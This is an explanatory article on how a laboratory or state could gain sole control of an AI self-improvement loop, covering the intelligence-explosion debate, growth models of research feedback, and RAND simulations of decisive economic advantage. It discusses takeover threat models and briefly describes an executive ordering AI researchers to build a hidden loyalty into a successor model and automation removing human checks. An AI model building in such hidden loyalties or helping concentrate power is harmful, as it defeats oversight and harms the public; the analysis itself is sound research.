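# Concentrated control of AI self-improvement by a state or a laboratory

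## What it means to control an AI self-improvement loop

In an AI self-improvement loop, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. In the strong form, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their successors with little or no human work. Whoever directs such a loop, whether a company, a government, or the two acting together, would decide what a very large and fast research workforce works on and who gets the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list the risk of "human takeover" separately from the risk that AI systems escape human control altogether.

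A small number of organisations train the most capable AI models. Most are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but a public body could do the same work, and the term laboratory covers both. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. Training and running a model require compute, meaning chips and time on them. A laboratory can use a new model in-house before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Researchers call this internal deployment, and a self-improvement loop would run this way, mostly out of public sight.

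### From assisted to automated research

Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to write better software. Someone has to choose a question, such as whether a different mix of training examples would help. Someone writes the code that assembles the mix and trains a small test model on it. The experiment runs on part of the laboratory's compute, and someone judges whether the gain is real and likely to hold at a larger scale. Findings that pass go into a full-sized training run, which produces the successor. The loop closes when the successor takes over some of these jobs in the next round.

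Three degrees of automation differ in who does each job.

| Step | Assisted | Mostly automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | People | People set directions, AI picks most experiments | AI |
| Write the code | AI drafts, people direct and check | AI | AI |
| Run the experiment | People, with AI help | AI | AI |
| Judge the result | People | AI, with people checking the important results | AI |
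| Train the successor | People | AI runs the training, people approve it | AI |

AI systems already do a growing share of this work, and there is no sharp line between the degrees of automation. A laboratory where AI writes nearly all the code still belongs in the assisted column if people choose every question and judge every answer. People can also keep control under full automation, because they can hand over all five jobs and still set the overall goal, pay for the chips and keep the power to stop the work.

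MacAskill and Moorhouse divide recent AI progress into three parts. The computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, added roughly another threefold, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Together, these gains were equivalent to increasing training computation more than 30-fold a year as of early 2025. Automated researchers could work directly on the algorithms and the later improvements, but adding more chips requires factories, electricity and a great deal of money, even if AI helps with the designs.

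### What a controller has to hold

Control over a loop has four parts: control of the compute, the weights, the instructions the AI researchers receive, and the decision to release or share what they produce. Different people can hold different parts.

A cloud company that rents a data centre to a laboratory can stop the research by switching off the machines, but it can't direct the research. Someone who steals the model's weights gets AI systems that can do research as well as the laboratory's could on the day of the theft. The thief still needs compute to run them in large numbers, and falls behind once the laboratory trains its next model.

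The instructions given to the AI researchers determine which questions they pursue and may also determine whose interests the next model serves. An executive who wrote the instructions alone could order the AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into that model. In a laboratory that depends on human staff, dozens or hundreds of people see some part of a major release, and one of them might object or go to a journalist. Automation removes many of those people for ordinary commercial reasons, since AI labour is cheap and people slow the work down, so the number of people with real influence can fall even if nobody is planning a power grab.

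By deciding whether to release a model, a leader controls diffusion, the spread of its methods and capabilities to followers. Selling access to the model brings in revenue, but it also lets rivals train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. A laboratory that keeps its best model in-house prevents this but gives up the revenue.

A sole controller, sometimes called a recursive sovereign, is an organisation that alone decides how to use a strong self-improvement loop. It has to hold all four parts or be able to overrule whoever holds them.

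A laboratory is the most obvious candidate to control the loop. It already has the model weights, writes the instructions, and owns or rents the compute. But it is vulnerable because its buildings, chips and executives are within some country's jurisdiction. A state commands law, force and territory, but it usually lacks people who know how to train a frontier model. A government that seized a laboratory today would need the researchers to keep working, which gives them some bargaining power. A fully automated laboratory would be easier to seize, because AI systems would do the research and the government would acquire them along with the building.

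The remaining possibility is a lab-state complex, in which a laboratory and a government jointly control AI development through contracts, orders, shared ownership or shared staff. Outsiders may struggle to tell which partner is in charge. The laboratory might keep formal ownership while officials decide who gets access, or officials might come to rely so heavily on its systems and advice that its executives set policy.

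### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician Irving John Good described the loop before anyone could build one. Good (1962) imagined raising a machine to the level of a "baby Newton", teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, which would lead to an "explosive development in science". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned this into a short deduction. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The deduction doesn't establish who would own the machine or how fast improvement would be, since each generation might be only slightly better than the last or take longer to build.

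In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far better than people at nearly all mental work). One could form if the leader in AI made a breakthrough and used the technology to stop others from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the lead this requires a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to allow "complete world domination". A sole controller of a self-improvement loop would not necessarily have this advantage, because it might control the best AI research in the world and still face armies,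 courts and markets that it cannot overrule.

Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, chiefly that it could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot solve together. But nothing outside a singleton corrects its mistakes. A badly run state loses people to emigration, falls behind its neighbours and can copy what works elsewhere, whereas a singleton has no neighbours to compete with or learn from.

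The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at length about whether one project could get so far ahead. They began in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias* and held a live debate in June 2011; the e-book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" was their word for a sudden take-off. A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours. "Local" meant that one project would grow on its own resources while the rest of the world barely advanced. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at below 1%, while Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

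Hanson argued that innovation normally consists mostly of small gains by many people who borrow from one another, so a project that works alone forgoes more than it can invent. Latecomers also seemed to have shared more in each great acceleration than in the one before. When farming spread through places such as Europe, the invading farmers supplied perhaps 20 to 50% of the later population, because the locals learned to farm in time to survive. Britain began the Industrial Revolution, but its neighbours soon shared the gains.

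Yudkowsky answered that earlier tools had improved only a small part of the work of making better tools. If an invention speeds up 5% of a team's performance by half, the team gains 2.5%, which may be too little to find the next invention. If it speeds up half of the performance by half, the team gains 25%. Kaj Sotala, summarising Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky for the e-book, compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When a fraction *f* of the work becomes *n* times faster, the whole becomes

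1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*]

times faster. Let AI make 90% of research a hundred times faster, and research as a whole speeds up only about ninefold, because the remaining tenth still runs at human speed. Automate that last tenth too and the figure is one hundred. This is why the step from mostly to fully automated development could matter more than all the steps before it. The same formula helps Hanson, though. Chips and electricity come from outside the laboratory, and as long as they do, part of the work stays at the outside world's pace.

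Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw today's frontier models. Hanson expected digital copies of human brains to come first, and Yudkowsky worried about a hand-coded program that nobody had noticed. Frontier models instead come from large companies that buy enormous amounts of compute from suppliers, which fits Hanson's picture of mutual dependence. The two also disagreed about whether AIs of different designs could pass on what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought this would be very hard, and the success of distillation is evidence against his view. Evidence from before full automation cannot settle much about their central disagreement, which is over what happens once the researchers themselves run on computers.

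In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain a decisive lead without any sudden jump. Kokotajlo started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, a great power 30 years ahead of its rivals could probably have conquered the world. At Christiano's pace, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years, which technology projects sometimes achieve. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that some project would reach such a position.

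Within months Kokotajlo found a flaw in the argument. A lead in ideas can grow while the lead in time stays the same. If a leader has 200 ideas, a follower has 100, and both double their stock every year, the difference grows from 100 to 200 to 400, but the follower is always exactly one year behind. If both also draw on a large pool of public ideas, the lead in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead through a period of very fast progress would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

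Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument but was still worried, and still thought that a company doing about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a take-off would probably have enough. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight its government if it could capture it through lobbying and political campaigning, which AI would have made far more effective. This is one way a lab-state complex could form with the laboratory in control. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and has since turned to prevention. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries.

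### Four conditions for a sole controller

A sole controller can emerge only if the loop runs fast, the resulting lead lasts even as the technology spreads, the lead converts into power, and few people hold it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that links the first three conditions: automated research yields a lead nobody can close, the lead yields a decisive strategic advantage, and the winner uses that advantage to neutralise its opponents. The doctrine also assumes that people can keep superintelligence under control, without which no state or laboratory could be the sole controller.

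No one has observed a complete case, so the available evidence covers only separate steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step of a catastrophe scenario does not automatically support the whole pathway, and the same is true here. To use invented numbers, if each of the four conditions had a 50% chance given the ones before it, all four would hold about 6% of the time. But the conditions are linked. If a fast loop raised the chance of each of the other three to 80%, the total would be about 26%, so an estimate that treats the conditions as independent could be badly off.

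Evidence about the loop's speed comes from measurements inside laboratories of how much AI accelerates research, and from growth models of whether better AI can outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. All the measurements come from loops that still include people, and Amdahl's law is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from them to loops without people.

Past gaps offer some evidence of whether a lead lasts, since researchers can measure how many months separate one laboratory or country from the next. Amadori and colleagues report the belief that, under full automation, any gap "could only grow over time". Kokotajlo's example of the cars shows that a gap in capability can grow without the follower falling more months behind. However, past gaps may understate how long a secretive leader could stay ahead, because they come from years in which leaders sold access to many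 of their best models.

The claim that control of the loop can be converted into power has the weakest evidence, which consists of economic simulations, war games, and historical cases in which someone briefly had a technology to themselves. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, cites the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The example shows that a moderate technical edge can produce a lopsided battle. But Bostrom's singleton would also need a way to overcome nuclear deterrence and the ability to stay in charge afterwards. The Gulf War is not evidence of either, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition did not go on to rule it.

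Researchers can more easily study how few people would hold the lead, because company charters, voting shares and government contracts already exist, and governments have begun giving orders to laboratories. Charters and contracts set out who has the right to decide, but in a crisis the decision may fall to whoever can actually get access to the weights and the data centres.

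## Growth models: when a head start widens and when it shrinks

Two of the conditions for a sole controller, a fast self-improvement loop and a lasting lead, depend on whether AI systems get better at research faster than the problems get harder. Each generation of AI can do research faster than the one before, but earlier generations have already found the easiest ideas. Economists have measured this effect in fields from farming to computer chips. Most models of AI self-improvement adapt an equation for innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

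### The growth equation

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, on a scale where doubling *S* doubles the useful work that a given set of chips can do. Let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *S* = *c* · *R*^λ · *S*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

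While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Now let AI do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good amounts to twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *S*, and

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β:

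- If *r* is above 1, growth gets faster as software improves, and each doubling of *S* takes less time than the last.
- If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.
- If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the research.

Good's deduction that a machine able to design better machines must set off an explosion therefore fails when *r* is below 1.

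In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine one AI researcher who writes a paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months and progress slows. If it needs only three, they take six weeks and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

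### A six-month head start

Suppose two laboratories have the same chips and methods, and the follower makes exactly the same progress as the leader, six months later. The leader takes six months to double the quality of its software for the first time. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's after each of the leader's doublings.

| Leader's doublings | Every doubling takes six months | Each takes 30% less time than the last | Each takes 30% more time than the last |
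|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times (month 6) | 2.0 times (month 6) | 2.0 times (month 6) |
| 2 | 2.0 (month 12) | 2.5 (month 10) | 1.7 (month 14) |
| 3 | 2.0 (month 18) | 3.4 (month 13) | 1.5 (month 24) |
| 4 | 2.0 (month 24) | 4.8 (month 15) | 1.3 (month 37) |
| 5 | 2.0 (month 30) | 7.3 (month 17) | 1.2 (month 54) |

The follower is six months behind in every cell, which illustrates Kokotajlo's distinction between a lead in time and a lead in capability. If λ is 1, the accelerating column corresponds to an *r* of about 2.1 and the slowing column to about 0.7.

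The accelerating column can't continue for long. Its doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinite software quality at month 20, by which point it no longer describes anything real. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that friction in finite systems usually bends such a curve into an S shape well before then. If the leader's progress flattens near some ceiling, the follower reaches the same ceiling six months later and the ratio returns to 1. In this model, even a very wide lead is temporary unless the leader uses those months to hold the follower back or finds a new line of research that raises the ceiling.

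### Estimates of *r* and of the first jump

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the total effort behind it has grown. If software quality doubled twice while cumulative effort doubled once, *r* is 2. Forethought relied mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI on image recognition between 2012 and 2022. The efficiency of these systems doubled about every nine months, and Epoch used the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort. The central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were scattered:

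- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard optimisation method
- 1.6 for how efficiently AI learns from trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for two things these figures leave out. Efficiency gains don't include entirely new abilities, and improvements made after the main training multiply the gains from better training. Each adjustment might as much as double *r*, so their best guess was about 1 to 4. Because all this progress took place while compute was growing quickly, they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a loop on fixed compute.

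Within that range, a head start can widen or shrink. If λ is 1 and *r* is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, almost exactly as in the accelerating column. If *r* is instead 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the gap closes faster than in the slowing column.

Even with a low *r*, a laboratory might jump ahead when it first automates its research. Forethought estimates that software efficiency had been doubling about every six months, and that full automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. The compute used to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and could soon run millions. At first, some copies would be much slower or more expensive than a human expert, so Eth and Davidson offer the speed-up only as a rough estimate.

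This example combines the two estimates. A leader automates six months before its rival, its first doubling takes one month, and *r* is 0.7, so progress slows from then on. When the rival automates, the leader's software is about 14 times better than the rival's. Six months later the ratio is about 3, and after another six months it is about 2. The head start does shrink, but only after the leader has been further ahead than at any point in the table above. A low *r* is therefore less reassuring than it looks, particularly if the leader could use its advantage within a few months.

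Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experts disagree about this because the existing estimates rest on flawed data and models. Researcher counts are a crude measure of effort, and it is hard to tell from historical data how much researchers contributed and how much came from their growing supply of chips. A reader made a similar complaint about a later paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and the reader worried that the formal presentation would make them look like evidence.

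### Experiments, teamwork and training time

An AI researcher can generate ideas quickly, but testing them takes compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. If useful experiments have to be as large as the newest models, a fixed stock of chips limits how many can be run, however capable the researchers are. *R* then stops rising with *S*, so the growth rate falls as *S*^(−β) and a head start shrinks whatever the value of *r*.

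Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. Researchers can also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Careful AI researchers would waste fewer runs on bugs and could stop failing experiments early. They could also work on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools and instructions for a finished model.

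Much depends on whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past advances in algorithms helped mostly at large scales. In the extreme case, better algorithms are useless without more training compute, so capability eventually stalls if the supply of chips is fixed. But laboratories may have found large-scale methods because they were looking for them at a time when everyone expected more chips. AI researchers on a fixed budget would have reason to look for methods that work on small runs. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

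Even with plenty of compute, a million researchers may not all be able to contribute. Most growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't hold without limit, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Researchers also need to avoid duplicating work and to combine their findings, and the tools available at any moment allow only a finite number of them to do so usefully. In Trammell's model, the effective research input is whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for coordinating them.

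If coordination improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. A six-month lead would then settle at a constant ratio, as in the first column of the table, but faster growth could push that ratio above 2.

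AI workers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without a training period. But they also tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to start a competitor. Trammell raises this as a reason to expect faster progress, but it also matters for concentration, because departing staff are one way a leader's methods reach its rivals.

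Hardly anyone has measured these limits. The closest experiment in Cunningham and colleagues had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and they kept making progress for longer. This is evidence of diminishing returns for mid-2026 agents on one narrow problem, but it doesn't show whether the cause was poor teamwork or a shortage of easy ideas.

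Training a large model may also take months, and an idea can't help with the next round of research until a model built with it is ready. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because laboratories can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. A 30-fold gain could make the next model ten times larger in effective terms and cut its training time to a third.

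*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI progress, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how much a small gain in AI capability boosts later research with how much harder research has become. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade. In a single cycle, a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number. If that number is 2 and a cycle lasts six months, an extra 1% of capability becomes at most an extra 2% after six months and 4% after a year. More compute raises this limit only if it shortens the cycle or strengthens the feedback.

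In Burtsev's basic model, extra money, chips and staff speed up progress but do not affect whether the reproduction number is above 1, the threshold for a self-amplifying loop. A rich laboratory can therefore advance very quickly without such a loop, and a laboratory can cross the threshold before its progress looks unusual from outside. Rivals or a government would then find it hard to tell from public model releases that a leader was about to pull away.

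### How close current AI is to the threshold

The simple equation assumes that doubling software quality doubles research effort, which is far from true while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore asked how much a better model adds to research now, and how much it would have to add for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without extra people or chips.

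Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research, the equivalent of *r*, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both appear to have roughly tripled each year. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by about 2.7, or 15% per point.

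For comparison, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since its coding agent came out in early 2025, so a fourfold gain would be about 9% per point, or roughly 60% of the required strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect, so 9% is probably too high. But they also believe the effect per point has been rising, so the latest models could have passed the threshold even though the average over the whole period is below it.

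In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 15% figure is more useful as something to measure than as a conclusion. A laboratory could estimate its own figure from internal records, and outsiders could ask it to publish the result.

Acceleration might also come in bursts, because Amdahl's law applies to the training process too. If AI can improve only one part of the process, progress stalls once that part takes almost no time, until AI learns to improve the rest. A leader that hit such a bottleneck would lose part of its advantage as followers made the same gains.

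### When followers copy

In the six-month example the follower learned nothing from the leader. Real followers read papers, hire staff, study products and train on the leader's outputs. A simple way to include this is to let the follower close a fixed share δ (delta) of the gap each month, with the gap counted in doublings. For two laboratories with equal compute and a small gap between them, the growth equation then implies that the lead widens only if

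(λ − β) × growth rate of *S* > δ

When *r* is 1 or less, the left side is zero or negative, and any amount of copying closes the gap. When *r* is above 1, acceleration widens the gap while copying narrows it. In the accelerating column of the table, a follower could hold a small gap steady at the start by closing about 5% of it a month, but after five doublings it would need to close about 30% a month. A copying method that is good enough today could therefore fail later, even if it gets no worse, because the leader is moving faster.

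Copying can also make everyone faster, including the leader. Burtsev compared a group of closed laboratories with an open network whose members share improvements. In the closed group, one laboratory starts right at the threshold and the others start below it, and the gaps between them gradually widen. In the open network, every member is below the threshold, but the network as a whole is above it because an advance in one member raises the productivity of the others. The open network takes 2.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, while the first closed laboratory takes 6.1 years, although the open network puts in 20% less effort. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the specific times mean little. Still, the model gives a mathematical form to Hanson's old argument against working alone, and it suggests that a leader that cuts itself off to protect its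 lead may also slow itself down.

### Dividing compute between research and customers

Two laboratories rarely have equal compute, and neither can use all of it for research because some chips are needed to serve customers. In the growth equation, *R* is therefore proportional to *S* times the number of chips a laboratory assigns to research.

Suppose the leader has 100,000 chips and uses 40% of them for research, while the follower has 60,000 and uses 80%. The follower then has 48,000 chips on research and the leader 40,000. If λ and *r* are both 1, the follower's software improves 20% faster. If the leader's software doubles every six months, the follower's doubles every five, and the follower closes a twofold gap in 30 months. With the higher *r* in the accelerating column, the same twofold software lead outweighs the follower's extra research chips, and the leader improves about a fifth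 faster than the follower.

Using chips to serve customers brings in revenue that can buy more chips later. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as another feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys compute, and the compute produces better AI. This loop can strengthen an acceleration that software alone could not sustain, although they expect it to work more slowly. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investment covers much of their spending. A leader could therefore put nearly all its chips into research for as long as its investors were willing to wait.

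A compute advantage also behaves differently from a head start. When *r* is below 1, a head start shrinks toward nothing, but an advantage in research chips leaves a permanent gap. In the long run, a laboratory with *k* times as many research chips as its rival has software better by a factor of

*k*^(*r* / (1 − *r*))

With twice the chips and an *r* of 0.7, the factor is about five. Slow progress alone would therefore not let a developer compete if it couldn't get chips, and whoever sells or rations chips could decide how many serious competitors there are.

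### What the models leave out

All these models reduce AI's abilities to one or two numbers. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help in the rest of the economy, and show that progress in narrow capabilities can accelerate without a similar acceleration in broad ones. A computer can check in minutes whether a program runs faster, but judging a new drug or a military plan takes longer and is less certain. A laboratory could be seven times ahead in AI research but only slightly ahead in anything it could use against a government.

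Full automation is also an assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a laboratory with a fixed number of people and chips, where better AI raises both the output on automated tasks and the share of tasks that AI can do. Because the model assumes that this share never quite reaches 100%, the strong form of the loop never occurs, and human researchers always keep some of their bargaining power.

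In these equations, the follower can't merge with another laboratory or ask its government to cut off the leader's chip supply, and the leader can't slow down to check whether its models are safe. The equations also leave out public opposition. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Any of these responses could affect the size of a lead more than the difference between an *r* of 0.9 and one of 1.1.

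The growth equation describes the quality of software, not the leader's power over others. A sevenfold advantage in software might bring great wealth or very little, depending on how quickly the leader can turn it into goods, weapons or influence before the follower catches up. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has simulated this conversion with the economy included in the feedback.

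## Simulations and arguments about turning a lead into lasting dominance

RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), modelled when a cycle in which AI revenue funds more chips, and more chips produce better AI, outpaces a follower's efforts to catch up. Sytsma defines a leader as having a decisive economic advantage once economic feedback keeps widening its lead and the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. The competitors in the model are two economies, or blocs of countries. A bloc could gain this advantage while several laboratories competed inside it, in which case no single actor would be in control.

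### How the gaps feed one another

The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in five things: technology (*x*), the use of AI across the economy, or deployment (*z*), AI hardware (*h*), other capital such as buildings and machines (*k*), and income (*y*). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means parity, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Three equations give the yearly change in the first three gaps:

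- change in *x* = φ + λx · *x* + β · *z*
- change in *z* = ξ + ρ · *x* + λz · *z* − τ · (*z* − *h*, if positive)
- change in *h* = ψ + μ · *y* + λh · *h*

The first term in each equation is a temporary head start. The three λ terms describe how a gap's size affects its rate of change, and are unrelated to the λ in the growth equation. A negative λ means that the gap shrinks as the follower copies and invests; at −0.14, it halves in about five years. A positive λx represents the self-improvement loop, in which better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to widen its lead despite copying.

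The remaining terms connect the gaps. Companies learn from using AI (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and income pays for hardware (μ). If deployment gets ahead of hardware, the hardware shortage holds deployment back (τ). In that case, *h* replaces *z* in the first equation because companies learn only from systems they can run.

Income depends on everything else:

*y* = 0.3 · *k* + 0.7 · (*x* + *z*)

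Hardware caps *z* here too. Sytsma ran the model with fast investment, where capital follows productivity immediately, and with slow investment, where it takes years to catch up. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays a widening gap but can't prevent it.

### Three routes to dominance

Self-reinforcing technology is the simplest route to lasting dominance. If λx is positive, the technology gap causes its own further growth, so the follower falls further behind even if nobody learns from deployment.

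A gap can also widen when λx and λz are both negative, if learning from deployment is strong enough. With plentiful hardware, the condition is

β · ρ > λx · λz

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by about 20% a year if left alone, which makes the right-hand side 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.25, the left-hand side is 0.0625 and the lead grows. Better AI attracts more users, their use improves the AI, and this cycle runs faster than the follower can copy.

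When hardware is scarce, the leader can widen its lead by reinvesting its income in chips and data centres. With fast investment, the condition becomes

β · μ > λx · (λh + μ)

One of Sytsma's example scenarios sets λx and λh at −0.15, β at 0.2 and μ at 0.05. The left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap closes, though by my calculation its slowest component would take about 30 years to halve. Doubling μ to 0.1 reverses the inequality. A chip shortage therefore slows the leader at first, but it can later hold back the follower if the leader can afford to build much more.

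### What 4,000 runs produced

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, drawing most of the other inputs at random from wide ranges. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome after 20 years.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
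| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

The share of runs in which the gap closes barely changes with the length of the head start, because the feedback terms alone determine whether a gap shrinks or grows. A longer head start only makes a growing gap larger by year 20. In runs with the middle outcome, the leader ended up only about 30% richer than the follower on average.

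Starting from parity, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades to become 100 times as large. For comparison, the economist Nouriel Roubini's optimistic forecast, which Sylvia Ma reported in the *South China Morning Post*, is that American potential growth will reach at most 10% a year within a quarter-century. With a 100-fold gap, a leader that spent 10% of its income on AI hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output every year.

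Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 82 runs, reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 and learning from deployment for two. Learning alone rarely produced a gap that large because hardware soon limited further deployment. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to the 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

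### How far the assumptions decide the result

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were positive. Within the ranges Sytsma chose for the other terms, a positive λx always widens the gap. Most of the divergence therefore follows from the range chosen for λx, and the percentages are not probabilities that a real leader would become dominant.

The results depended heavily on the sign of λx. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have been positive, and 1,942 of those runs (roughly 78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (about 5%). If one draw in five had been positive instead of five in eight, the overall figure would have been about 20% rather than 51%. Extreme dominance was rare in the model without the feedback that researchers disagree about, although the shorter essay concludes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions".

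The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on guesses. Sytsma started from Forethought's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software and chose a fourfold speed-up. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after copying. With software improving by 1.4 logarithmic units a year, the leader gains

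0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

units a year on the follower. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the figure would be about 0.2.

Using this figure for λx creates a further problem. In the calculation, the leader pulls away at a steady rate of about 65% a year, while λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At a 100-fold technology gap, a λx of 0.5 makes the leader pull away tenfold a year. The model therefore understates this effect for small leads and greatly overstates it for large ones.

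Sytsma notes that catching up might get easier as the gap grows, since the follower would have more to copy. If the equations included this effect, some of the gaps that now grow without limit would instead be very large but finite. The values for learning from deployment and for how readily better AI spreads through the economy have no empirical basis, so Sytsma let both range from zero to one.

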